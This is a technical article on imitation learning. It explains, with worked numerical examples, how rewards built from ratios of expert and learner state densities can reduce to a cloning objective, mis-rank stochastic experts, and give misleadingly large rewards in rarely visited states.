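# Correcting misleading density-ratio rewards in imitation learning by dividing by a mixture of expert and learner state densities

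## How does an imitation learner turn demonstrations into a reward?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns a task from recorded demonstrations by an expert, which may be a person or another program. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to score, such as driving or grasping an object. Some imitation learners estimate how often the expert visits each situation, turn that estimate into a score, and then practise to increase the score. In *Probability Density Estimation Based Imitation Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) noticed that one natural score of this kind can become enormous where it should be small, and they fixed it by changing the denominator. Explaining the problem and the fix requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error.

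### States, actions and densities

For example, suppose a robot moves around a ring of three rooms: a dock, a shelf and a bench. Its state is the room it is in. At each step, its action is either to wait or to move to the next room. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of action a in state s. The expert starts at the dock and always moves to the next room.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add a reward r(s,a), a number the robot receives after each action, and the robot would adjust its policy to maximize the discounted total. In this total, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its original value.

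An imitation learner has no such reward, only a record of where the expert went and what it did there. One useful summary of that record is the state density, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s)

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the densities sum to one. Liu and colleagues omit that factor, but it is the same for every density and cancels in any ratio. The expert is at the dock at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on, so the dock's density is 0.1/(1 − 0.9³) = 0.369. The expert always reaches the shelf one step after the dock, so the shelf's density is 0.9 times the dock's, and the bench's is 0.9 times the shelf's.

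The state-action density counts the state and the action together:

ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Since the policy chooses its action from the current state alone, each probability in this sum equals P(s_t = s) times π(a|s). The factor π(a|s) does not depend on t, so it comes out of the sum, and what remains is the state density:

ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_π(s) π(a|s)

A clumsier robot waits half the time in every room. The density of each state is γ times the density flowing in from the previous step, plus 1 − γ if the state is the starting one. For the dock, this balance equation is ρ(dock) = 0.1 + 0.9 × [0.5 ρ(dock) + 0.5 ρ(bench)], and solving it together with the equations for the other two rooms gives the right-hand column. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) imposes the same balance as a constraint when it searches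 for a density close to an expert's.

| Room | Expert, ρ_e(s) | Robot that waits half the time, ρ_π(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Shelf | 0.332 | 0.329 |
| Bench | 0.299 | 0.269 |

The two columns are close, although the clumsy robot departs from the expert on half of its steps on average. The state-action densities distinguish the robots, because waiting at the dock has density 0 for the expert and 0.402 × 0.5 = 0.201 for the clumsy robot.

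*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) recalls two facts that make these densities useful. First, each state-action density belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's density also matches the expert's policy, at least in the states that the expert visits. Second, for any reward function, a policy's expected discounted total reward equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward under its state-action density, so the policy affects the total only through that density.

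### Copying, or practising for a reward

Behavioural cloning, the most direct way to imitate, uses neither densities nor rewards. It fits a policy to the demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. Its weakness is that the demonstrations cover only the expert's path. If the building had a fourth room that the expert never entered, a cloned policy that ended up there would have no example to copy, and its next action might take it further from that path.

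*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the classic analysis of how a cloned policy's errors compound. In a task of H steps, each worth at most 1, a policy that errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states can lose reward on the order of εH², because one error can ruin every later step. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is the entire value of the task. The paper also proves that the lost reward grows at most in proportion to H when the policy is trained with a logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic, and one policy is shared across all steps.

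Imitation is harder when actions are continuous, as with the torques on a robot arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer errors that grow exponentially with H, even in systems that damp small disturbances on their own. Widely spread demonstrations avoid this, and more complex policies can too. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that predicting actions from past states reduces how much errors compound, whether the robot commits to several actions at once or predicts each one from an older state.

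The exponential bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also covers methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations but never practise with it. A reward helps when the learner can act in the environment or a simulator, leave the demonstrated states, see its reward fall, and find a way back that nobody demonstrated. Cloning does not need this access. The reward also has to be meaningful in states outside the demonstrations, which depends heavily on how well the learner estimates densities.

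### Estimating a density from samples

With a few discrete states, the learner can estimate the density by counting the visits to each state and dividing by the total, discounting later steps if the estimate must match the definition exactly. For continuous states, it can fit a Gaussian, a single hump described by a mean and a covariance. A Gaussian is smooth and takes little compute, but it can be badly wrong. If an expert passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the Gaussian may peak in the middle, on the obstacle. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every recorded point and sums them, which allows any shape but requires choosing the width of the bumps. For continuous states with discrete actions, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the state density separately and multiplying it by the output of a classifier that predicts the action.

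Normalizing flows are the neural-network option. A flow f is an invertible function that maps data x to a variable z with a simple known density p_Z, usually a Gaussian. The density of x then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Training adjusts f until the recorded data have the highest possible likelihood.

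All these estimators work less well as the number of dimensions grows. A table with ten bins per dimension needs 10,000 cells for a state of four numbers. The simulated Humanoid, a standard test robot, has 376 numbers in its state and 17 in its action, so its table would need 10^393 cells. A demonstration of a thousand steps would fill at most a thousand of them. Kernels do little better, because almost all points are far apart in so many dimensions. Flows can find structure that the simpler methods miss, but they overfit when there are few demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) adds random noise to the recorded states to counter this. Liu and colleagues list high-dimensional states, such as images, as an unsolved problem for their own method.

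### Paying the learner the expert's density

In *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020) use an estimate of the density ρ_e(s,a) as a reward. Dividing that estimate by ρ_e(s) would instead give the expert's policy, but they point out that this amounts to behavioural cloning and has the same compounding errors.

The simplest version gives the learner a reward of ρ_e(s) for being in state s. The learner then maximises the average of ρ_e(s) under its own density. This average is largest when all the weight is on the state with the highest reward, so the best policy goes to the expert's most visited state and stays there if it can. In the ring, that state is the dock. A perfect reinforcement learner would wait there forever, because waiting yields 0.369 per step, while the expert's own rounds yield only 0.369² + 0.332² + 0.299² = 0.336 on average.

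Rewarding state-action pairs prevents the learner from exploiting the reward this way, because the expert never waits and ρ_e(dock, wait) is zero. The problem returns if the expert sometimes waits. If the expert were the robot that waits half the time, no pair would have a higher density than waiting at the dock, and waiting there forever would give a reward of 0.201 per step, against 0.171 for the expert's actual behaviour. *Density-Based Reward Modeling*, part of the documentation for the open-source library imitation, warns of learners that copy just a few high-frequency states, and offers a separate density for each time step as a partial remedy.

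The remedy of Kim and colleagues, Neural Density Imitation, starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. Its negative splits into two terms:

−KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_e) = E_{ρ_π}[log ρ_e(s,a)] + H(ρ_π)

The first term is an ordinary reward, the logarithm of the expert's density. The second is the entropy of the learner's density, which is large when the learner spreads its time over many states. With the ring's state densities, the log reward alone is still higher for waiting at the dock (−1.00 per step) than for the expert's rounds (−1.09). Adding the entropy, which is 0 for waiting and 1.09 for the rounds, brings the totals to −1.00 and 0, so the expert's rounds now score higher.

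Nobody has a formula for ρ_π, and the learner can only sample from it by acting. Kim and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on the entropy, built from the randomness of the policy and the mutual information between consecutive states. Mutual information measures how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about the next. The bound assumes deterministic environments in which different actions always lead to different next states. The method fits the expert's density once, then runs reinforcement learning on the log of that density plus bonuses for policy randomness and mutual information.

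With one demonstration on the Humanoid, the energy-based version (a neural network that learns the log density up to a constant) scored 5,305 against the expert's 5,417, while behavioural cloning scored 353. A version with an autoregressive density model, which predicts each number from the ones before it, also did well on the Humanoid. On the four-legged Ant, it scored only 555 against the expert's 4,362 because the learner moved toward false peaks in the fitted density.

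Researchers disagree about how much the entropy bound contributes. When Kim and colleagues removed the mutual-information bonus in their experiments on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, the robot ran faster than the expert and its score rose to 5,658, above the expert's 4,142. But the measured gap between the learner's policy and the expert's doubled, from 0.17 to 0.35. Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, call the bound superfluous because the scores did not suffer without it. That seems right about task performance, but the bonus does seem to improve imitation. The average gap was smaller with it on all five test robots, though on some the difference was less than the spread between runs.

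Freund and colleagues also estimated the expert's density with a flow and used its log as the whole reward. Their learner scored about 0 on a scale where the expert scores 1. Kim and colleagues had reached expert-level scores with a very similar reward. Both groups used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, which adds a bonus for random actions, so the density model is the most likely reason for the difference. Neither group isolated its effect.

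### Comparing the expert's density with the learner's own

The alternative to bounding the entropy is to estimate the learner's density as well and include it in the reward. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) does this for robots that must divide their time among states according to a given target distribution. With the expert's density as the target, the reward is log ρ_e(s) − log ρ_π(s), which is positive in states the learner visits too rarely and negative in states it visits too often. For the robot that waits half the time, the reward is −0.09 at the dock, +0.01 at the shelf and +0.10 at the bench, which mildly encourages it to spend more time at the bench.

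This reward depends on the policy it is meant to improve. Standard reinforcement learning is designed for a fixed reward, so in practice the learner freezes the current estimate while it updates the policy. Freezing it for too long makes the policy oscillate. A robot that fully maximised the three numbers above would walk to the bench and stay there, with 81% of its density in that room. The next estimate would make the bench the worst room of the three, and the robot would leave again. Lee and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always counters the opponent's last move never settles on a strategy. They fit the density to the average of all past policies instead.

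Most imitation methods keep the simpler alternation and refresh the reward often. Chirra and colleagues describe the usual loop as running the current policy, estimating the density ratio from the new data, converting it into rewards, and updating the policy. In adversarial imitation, a classifier that separates expert from learner data supplies the ratio. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the densities directly. Their learner first "watches" by fitting the expert's densities to the demonstrations once. It then "tries" by acting for a set number of steps and refitting its own state density to the states it visited, and "learns" by updating its policy against the refreshed reward. The plain form of this reward is ρ_e(s,a)/ρ_π(s).

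However, estimating the two densities separately is unreliable. Freund and colleagues fitted one flow to the expert's data and another to the learner's, then used the log of their ratio as the learner's reward. The best variant scored 0.158 on the scale where the expert scores 1. They partly attribute this to each flow having to estimate densities for data unlike anything in its training set, which flows are known to do badly.

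## Why should the ratio of expert density to learner density reproduce the expert?

Freund and colleagues' failed experiment leaves open whether the ratio would work if the learner knew both densities exactly. Liu and colleagues answer this with two theorems about the plain ratio reward:

r(s,a) = ρ_e(s,a)/ρ_π(s) = t(s) π_e(a|s)

Here t(s) = ρ_e(s)/ρ_π(s) is the density ratio, which is above one when the learner visits state s less often than the expert does. The other factor is the probability that the expert would take action a in state s. The reward is therefore highest for doing what the expert would do in states the learner visits too rarely.

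### The learner's density cancels

Take the robot that waits half the time. Waiting earns nothing, because the expert never waits, and moving on earns t(s).

| Room | Robot's share of time | Reward for moving on | Average reward contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.402 | 0.918 | 0.185 |
| Shelf | 0.329 | 1.010 | 0.166 |
| Bench | 0.269 | 1.111 | 0.149 |

Each entry in the last column is the share of time the robot spends in that room, multiplied by the reward there and by the robot's 50% chance of moving. The robot's own densities cancel, so each entry is exactly half of the expert's density in that room, and the total is 0.5.

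The same thing happens for any policy that visits all of the expert's states. Its average reward is

J(π) = Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) [ρ_e(s)/ρ_π(s)] π_e(a|s)

The two copies of ρ_π(s) cancel, which leaves

J(π) = Σ_s ρ_e(s) Σ_a π(a|s) π_e(a|s)

It remains to show that no policy scores higher than the expert, whose score is J(π_e) = Σ_s ρ_e(s) Σ_a π_e(a|s)². Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 completes the argument for a deterministic expert, one that always takes the same action in a given state. For such an expert, Σ_a π_e(a|s)² is at least as large as Σ_a π(a|s)² for any other policy. With discrete actions, probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so squaring them cannot increase them, and the sum of squares is at most 1. A deterministic policy reaches 1, while a policy that chooses evenly among three actions gets 1/3.

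Theorem 2 then combines this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the sum of products of two lists of numbers by their sums of squares:

(Σ_a π π_e)² ≤ (Σ_a π²)(Σ_a π_e²) ≤ (Σ_a π_e²)²

In the second step, Theorem 1, Liu and colleagues take square roots and average over the expert's states to get J(π) ≤ J(π_e). They conclude that the optimal policy is the expert's.

The inequality allows ties, but a policy can tie with a deterministic expert only if it behaves the same way. If the expert always takes action a_e(s) in state s, the inner sum is π(a_e(s)|s), the learner's probability of taking that action. J(π) can equal 1 only if the learner takes the expert's action with certainty in every state the expert visits. A learner that does this and starts where the expert starts never leaves the expert's states, so its choices elsewhere make no difference.

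The proof depends on dividing by the state density alone. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) showed in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that if the denominator is the learner's state-action density instead, ρ_π(s,a) cancels and the average reward is Σ ρ_e(s,a) = 1 for every policy, so the learner has nothing to improve. Liu and colleagues' version keeps π(a|s) out of the denominator, so the learner's score still depends on its actions, though not on the states it visits.

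### What remains is a cloning objective

In its exact form, the plain ratio reward maximises the remaining formula, which is the average of π(a|s) over the expert's state-action pairs. This closely resembles behavioural cloning, which usually maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the same pairs. Anyone with demonstrations could compute the average of π(a|s) directly, without a density estimator, a simulator or reinforcement learning.

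For a deterministic expert, 1 − J(π) is the learner's error rate in the expert's states, which is the ε in the classic analysis of compounding errors. J does not depend on where those errors lead. Suppose the ring has a fourth room, a storeroom that the robot can enter but never leave. One robot waits on 1% of its steps. A second robot enters the storeroom on 1% of its steps in the other rooms, and therefore spends 8.3% of its discounted time there. Both have J = 0.99. The second robot collects no reward in the storeroom, but because it spends less time in the other three rooms, the ratio in those rooms rises by 8% to 10%, which exactly offsets the lost reward.

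The missing logarithm may matter too. Foster and colleagues' proof of a linear bound on lost reward relies on the logarithmic loss, so it does not apply to the plain average of π(a|s).

How much does a learner give up by ignoring where it goes? Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this by comparing cloning with a method that differs from it, on paper, by one term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two state-action densities splits as follows:

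KL(ρ_e(s,a) ‖ ρ_π(s,a)) = KL(ρ_e(s) ‖ ρ_π(s)) + E_{ρ_e(s)}[KL(π_e(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))]

The last term is the cloning objective, and the first penalises the learner for not going where the expert goes. Their method, FAIRL, minimises the whole expression by reinforcement learning, with the reward (ρ_e/ρ_π) log(ρ_π/ρ_e) computed from state-action densities. The ratio ρ_e/ρ_π provides no signal on its own, but multiplying it by the logarithm prevents the cancellation.

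With four demonstrations, FAIRL scored 7,924 on Half-Cheetah and 6,607 on Ant, while behavioral cloning scored −62 and 82. With 32 demonstrations, cloning scored only 872 and 147. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the advantage over cloning.

That conclusion looks too strong for the experiment. FAIRL also trained in the simulator, while cloning did not, and the demonstrations kept only every twentieth step. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that cloning nearly matched the expert on similar simulated robots from a single complete demonstration, once they added weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting. They attribute this to the tasks, where transitions are deterministic and episodes start almost identically, so errors hardly compound. Matching states probably does help, but these benchmarks give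 little evidence of how much it would help elsewhere.

Li and colleagues mainly study a similar reduction to cloning. ValueDice is an imitation method that aims to match state-action densities and can run offline, on demonstrations alone. Its offline objective provides guidance only in states that appear in the demonstrations. Li and colleagues prove that when the discount factor is zero, the cloned policy is one of its optima. They also prove that, given one demonstration and a task of finite length, the cloned policy is the only optimum for a related method that minimises the sum of absolute differences between densities.

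A known lower bound limits what any offline method can achieve. In the worst case, with |S| states and m demonstrated state-action pairs, the loss is at least on the order of |S|/((1 − γ)² m), capped at the maximum possible loss. Cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound should also apply to an exact maximiser of J(π), because finding one requires only the demonstrations. ValueDice reduces to cloning because it has no access to the environment, whereas the plain ratio reward reduces to cloning algebraically, however long the learner practises.

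### States the learner never visits

The cancellation divides by ρ_π(s), so the learner must visit every state that the expert visits. The reward is undefined in any state the learner never visits. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), which uses similar ratios to learn from a fixed dataset, sets them to zero wherever the denominator is zero. Chirra and colleagues note that the ratio is formally a Radon–Nikodym derivative, which expresses one distribution as a reweighting of another. This derivative exists only if the distribution in the denominator covers the one in the numerator.

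*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of imitation methods for modelling how people travel, gives the same condition for methods that reweight logged data. In those methods, the denominator is the density of the logged data, which stays fixed. In Liu and colleagues' method, the denominator is the learner's own density, so the condition has to hold for every policy during training, including the poor early ones.

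Suppose a robot moves from the dock to the shelf and then waits there forever, although it would move on correctly if someone placed it at the bench. The formula for J gives this robot 0.369 for the dock and 0.299 for the bench, or 0.668 in total. Its real average reward is only 0.369, because it never reaches the bench.

Theorem 2 still holds despite this problem when states and actions are discrete. The states a policy doesn't visit only remove nonnegative terms from the sum, so the formula can overstate the policy's reward but never understate it. The expert visits all of its own states, so its sum loses no terms.

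Any policy that gives every action some probability also meets the condition, though perhaps only in theory. If reaching a room takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. The ratio in that room is large enough to make up for this in the exact average, but a learner that practises for a few thousand steps will almost certainly never reach the room. The learner's density there is close to zero, and dividing by such small values also causes misleading rewards once the learner has to estimate its density.

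### Experts that vary their actions

Theorem 2 assumes a deterministic expert, and the assumption is necessary. Suppose the expert passes a pillar on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40% of the time, ending up in the same place either way. The learner's score at the pillar is Σ_a π(a|s) π_e(a|s), so a learner that copies the expert's proportions scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while one that always goes left scores 0.60. In general, this score is largest when the learner always takes the expert's most common action. The proof fails at Theorem 1 because the sum of squared action probabilities is 1 for the learner that always goes left and only 0.52 for the expert.

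Statisticians know this problem from weather forecasting. If the policy is treated as a forecast of what the expert will do, the plain ratio reward is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, call this the Naive Linear Score and show that it is improper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than its true belief. The score favours a narrow spike at the most likely outcome. If all outcomes are equally likely, it cannot distinguish between forecasts, so an expert that went left half the time would give every learner the same 0.5. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also find the linear score improper, "despite its intuitive appeal".

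Both papers describe the same repair, which is to double the linear score and subtract the forecast's sum of squares. For a policy this gives

2 Σ_a π(a|s) π_e(a|s) − Σ_a π(a|s)² = Σ_a π_e(a|s)² − Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_e(a|s))²

The right-hand side is largest when π equals π_e. At the pillar, copying the expert now scores 0.52 and always going left scores 0.20. Liu and colleagues observe that Σ_a π(a|s)² measures how deterministic a policy is, much as entropy measures how random it is, but they do not subtract it from their objective.

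A standard entropy bonus is not a full substitute. At the pillar, with the density ratio at one, the learner reproduces the 60/40 split only if the bonus has a weight of 0.49. A 90/10 split requires a weight of 0.36, so no single weight suits an expert that is more variable in some states than in others. Ordinary cloning avoids this problem because it uses the logarithmic score, which is proper. Under mild conditions, it is essentially the only proper score for continuous outcomes that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome.

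The failure looks different if the two choices lead to different places. Suppose that at the start of each episode the expert goes into the left-hand room 60% of the time and the right-hand room 40% of the time, and stays there, with only one action available in either room. At γ = 0.9, copying the expert scores 0.952. Always going left scores only 0.60, because the learner gets no reward from the right-hand room. But a learner that goes right once in a thousand episodes scores 0.960, more than the copy, because the density ratio in the right-hand room is then 400, which makes up for how rarely the learner goes there. No policy is optimal in this example, because going right less often always scores slightly better, as long as the learner still sometimes goes right.

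### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, the sums over actions become integrals and a deterministic policy becomes a Dirac delta, an infinitely tall and narrow spike at one action. The integral of its square is infinite, and Liu and colleagues say that "intuitively" this integral is therefore at least as large as the one for any other policy. In their example, rectangular densities of height 0.5, 1 and 2 have squares that integrate to 0.5, 1 and 2, so the narrower densities have larger integrals.

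This is not enough for Theorem 2 because the integral is infinite for every deterministic policy, including one that always applies the wrong torque. The Cauchy–Schwarz step then gives only an infinite upper bound on J(π).

The conclusion still seems to hold for a deterministic expert, but for a different reason. We can replace the spike with a Gaussian of small width σ centred on the expert's action. For any σ above zero, the learner does best by always choosing that action, and this remains true as σ shrinks towards zero.

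If the expert's variation is real, the same calculation gives a score of 0.282/σ to a learner that copies a Gaussian expert and 0.399/σ, or 41% more, to one that always chooses the centre. Gneiting and Raftery give a similar example, in which a uniform forecast within 0.83 of the centre of a Gaussian with σ = 1 earns a higher linear score than the true Gaussian. Subtracting the integral of the squared policy fixes this for spread-out policies but fails for a deterministic one, because that integral is then infinite.

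In practice the learner fits a density of finite width to the expert's actions. This gives it an incentive to choose the action at the peak of the fitted density, whether the width comes from real variation in the expert's actions or only from the choice of estimator.

### The reward changes with the policy

Theorem 2 compares policies that receive different rewards. Liu and colleagues use ρ_π(s) as the denominator when they compute J(π), but ρ_e(s) when they compute J(π_e). For a deterministic expert, the density ratio is then one everywhere, and each of the expert's actions earns exactly 1. The theorem shows that the expert scores highest when each policy's reward is calculated from its own density.

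A reinforcement learning algorithm solves a different problem, because it works with a fixed reward. Liu and colleagues update theirs after 10 learning steps in one experiment and after 5,000 in the other. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), which learns from an expert's sequence of states without seeing its actions, also uses a reward that depends on the current policy, but holds it fixed until the policy converges, then recomputes it and repeats the process. *f-IRL* (2020) instead aims to recover a stationary reward, one that does not depend on the learner's current policy, and points out that adversarial imitation and the state-matching method of Lee and colleagues do not produce one.

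If π_0 is the policy that the learner had when it last calculated the reward, a new policy π earns on average

Σ_s ρ_π(s) [ρ_e(s)/ρ_{π_0}(s)] Σ_a π(a|s) π_e(a|s)

The two learner densities belong to different policies and no longer cancel. Unlike in the cloning objective, the states the new policy visits affect its score again, and the learner can raise its score by moving towards states that π_0 rarely visited. Theorem 2 does not guarantee that the highest-scoring policy is the expert's.

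## How does the estimated ratio come to reward states the expert rarely visits?

A frozen ratio draws the learner towards states it has rarely visited, which is useful if the expert spends a lot of time there and harmful if the expert hardly ever goes there either. Liu and colleagues call the harmful case the misleading reward problem. They describe a learner reaching a state it has never encountered, where the estimated density ρ̂_π(s) is close to zero. Dividing by this density produces a reward far above that of ordinary states, so the learner pursues the reward instead of imitating the expert.

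One proposed explanation is error in the estimate of the learner's density. An estimator fitted to only some of the states a policy visits may assign almost no density to the rest, which can make the ratio extreme there. Fitting it to more states would partly help but requires more steps in the environment. This explanation seems incomplete, because the ratio can be just as extreme when both density estimates are exact.

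### Neglected states and empty states

Suppose the expert spends 30% of its time in a building's workshop and 0.03% in its cupboard, while the learner spends 0.1% of its time in the workshop and 0.0001% in the cupboard. The expert-to-learner density ratio is 300 in both rooms.

The learner needs a high reward in the workshop, since it should be spending 30% of its time there. In the cupboard, its shortfall is less than 0.03% of its time, and correcting it would barely improve its imitation of the expert. The difference between the expert and learner densities (0.299 in the workshop and 0.0003 in the cupboard) would distinguish the two rooms, but the ratio is the same in both.

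Liu and colleagues compare two states where the expert's density is 1 and the learner's is 0.1 and 0.05, so the plain ratio reward is 10 times the probability of the expert's action in the first state and 20 times in the second. The learner visits both states much less often than the expert does, so a high reward would push it in the right direction. But the second reward is twice the first, which looks wrong because the expert visits the two states equally often and the gap between 0.1 and 0.05 could easily be noise.

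### A learner narrower than the expert

A state with one dimension makes the harmful case easier to see. Let the expert's position x follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the learner's follow a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation 0.5. Dividing one density by the other gives

t(x) = 0.5 exp(1.5x²)

| Position x | Expert's density | Learner's density | Ratio t(x) |
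|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.00027 | 202 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 365,000 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |

The expert spends only about 6 in 100,000 of its steps beyond ±4. But even when both densities are exact, the ratio at x = 4 is 26 billion times the ratio at the centre, which the expert visits most often.

The cause is the difference in width. For Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations σ_e and σ_π, the ratio is

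t(x) = (σ_π/σ_e) exp[(x²/2)(1/σ_π² − 1/σ_e²)]

If the learner is narrower than the expert, the bracket is positive and the ratio grows without limit as x moves away from the centre, because the learner's density shrinks much faster in the tails than the expert's. If the learner is wider, the bracket is negative and the problem disappears. With σ_π = 2, the ratio is 2 at the centre and 0.005 at x = 4.

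The ratio also grows without bound when the widths are equal but the means differ. If both standard deviations are 1, the expert's mean is 0 and the learner's mean is −1, the ratio is exp(x + 0.5), which is about 90 at x = 4 and keeps growing with x. With several dimensions, the same problem occurs even if the learner is narrower than the expert along only one of them. A learner that has not yet discovered part of the task is likely to be narrower in some direction, so the problem should be common early in training.

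Statisticians call the same ratio an importance weight. They weight each point from one distribution by the ratio of the two densities so that the data can stand in for data from the other. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that for two Gaussians, the variance of this weight is finite only if the denominator's standard deviation is more than 0.707 times the numerator's. The learner in the table has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is too small to meet this condition.

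They also trained a classifier on reweighted data. It learned successfully when the denominator's standard deviation was 0.75 times the numerator's. At 0.3 times, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points, because a few extreme points had such large weights that they determined the result.

Because the variance is infinite at σ_π = 0.5, a perfect imitator would have an infinite expected score if this ratio were held fixed as the reward. Its expected score is the average of t over the expert's states, ∫ρ_e²/ρ_π, which equals the average of t² over the learner's states. The tails, which the imitator would rarely visit, would contribute all but a finite part of the score. Any policy with tails at least as wide as the expert's would also have an infinite score, so the reward could not be used to rank these policies.

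Estimation error makes the problem in the tails worse. Neither estimator is likely to have any data near x = 4, so the reward there depends entirely on how the fitted curves extrapolate. If the learner's fitted standard deviation is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the ratio at the centre falls from 0.50 to 0.45, while the ratio at x = 4 rises about 1,600-fold.

### How the policy update finds the tail

These enormous rewards barely affect the average score of the policy that produced them. The learner in the table goes beyond ±4 only about once in 8 × 10¹⁴ steps, so the region contributes just 0.00006 to the average ratio of 1. That contribution equals the fraction of time the expert spends there.

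The cancellation ends once the learner changes its policy while the reward stays frozen. If the new policy spends one step in a million near x = 4, those steps alone add about 13,000 to the average reward. If it could stay there, the average reward would be 13 billion.

A learner is very unlikely to reach x = 4 by chance, but it can get there gradually because the ratio rises at every step away from the centre, from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and 2.2 at x = 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm that makes slightly better-rewarded actions more likely will move the learner outwards little by little, and the reward increases faster the further it goes.

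The other factor in the reward, π_e(a|s), offers some protection because the learner receives the large reward only for taking the expert's action. An expert at x = 4 presumably heads back towards the centre, so a learner that waited there would get nothing. But the learner could still go out without a reward, take one step back for a reward of 13 billion, and repeat.

The protection is weaker when the learner has to estimate the expert's action. On Pendulum, a simulated task of swinging a pole upright, Liu and colleagues fit one Gaussian to the expert's states and another to its state-action pairs. Dividing the second density by the first models the expert's average action as a linear function of the state. In states the expert rarely visits, the large reward therefore goes to the action that this function predicts, whether or not the expert would take it.

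Refreshing the reward eventually corrects the error, because once the learner has spent time in the tail, its estimated density there rises and the reward drops. Until then, the reward works like an exploration bonus, which can be useful in moderation, but this one has no upper limit. On Pendulum, the 5,000 learning steps between refreshes give the learner time to follow a bad reward. Liu and colleagues found that the plain ratio reward performed poorly on this task and took this as a sign of the misleading reward problem. That is plausible, though a low score alone does not show which states attracted the learner.

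### Errors in the expert's density

So far we have assumed that the expert's density is correct. If the estimate ρ̂_e(s,a) is too high by ε, the reward is too high by ε/ρ_π(s). An error of 0.0005 adds 0.001 to the reward in a state where the learner's density is 0.5, but 500 where it is one in a million. The density ratio also multiplies errors in the estimated action probabilities. If a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two actions in a state unlike any in its training data, a density ratio of 20 widens the gap between their rewards from 0.2 to 4. Liu and colleagues mention this wide variation in reward among actions as part of the problem.

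Both problems combine in the earlier example of an expert that passes an obstacle on either side. The obstacle is at x = 0, and the expert's positions are split evenly between clusters around x = −1 and x = 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single Gaussian fitted to these positions has a standard deviation of 1.02 and peaks at the obstacle, where it overestimates the expert's density by a factor of about 50,000.

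If the learner always passes on the right, with the same spread of 0.2, its density at the obstacle is tiny and happens to equal the expert's true density there. The correct ratio at the obstacle is therefore 1, but the estimated ratio is about 50,000. On the right-hand path, which is safe, the estimated ratio is 0.12, and it rises continuously from there to the obstacle. The ratio is even higher on the left-hand path, where the learner needs to go more often, but to get there from the right-hand path it has to go through the obstacle.

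A better density model would fix this example, but another error comes from the demonstrations. In *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022) show how chance events in a small set of demonstrations can make a non-expert action look attractive. They study moment matching, a family of methods in which the learner picks the policy whose visits most closely match the demonstrated ones.

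The proof uses a task with two states, pictured here as a drone flying over a road or over trees. With 100 demonstrations, the drone starts over the trees one time in ten and over the road otherwise. The expert's first action leaves it over the road or the trees with equal probability, and it stays there for the rest of the flight. When the drone starts over the trees, another action would keep it there for certain, but the expert never takes it.

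On average, 50 of the 100 demonstrated flights end over the trees, but by chance the number is 55 or more about 18% of the time. If it is 55, a learner that always takes the expert's action does not quite match the demonstrations, because it ends up over the trees in 50% of its flights. A learner that takes the wrong action whenever it starts over the trees ends up there in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55% of its flights, a perfect match. The wrong action creates a mismatch at the first step but improves the match at every later step. In flights of at least four steps, the improvement outweighs the mismatch, so the matching learner chooses the wrong action.

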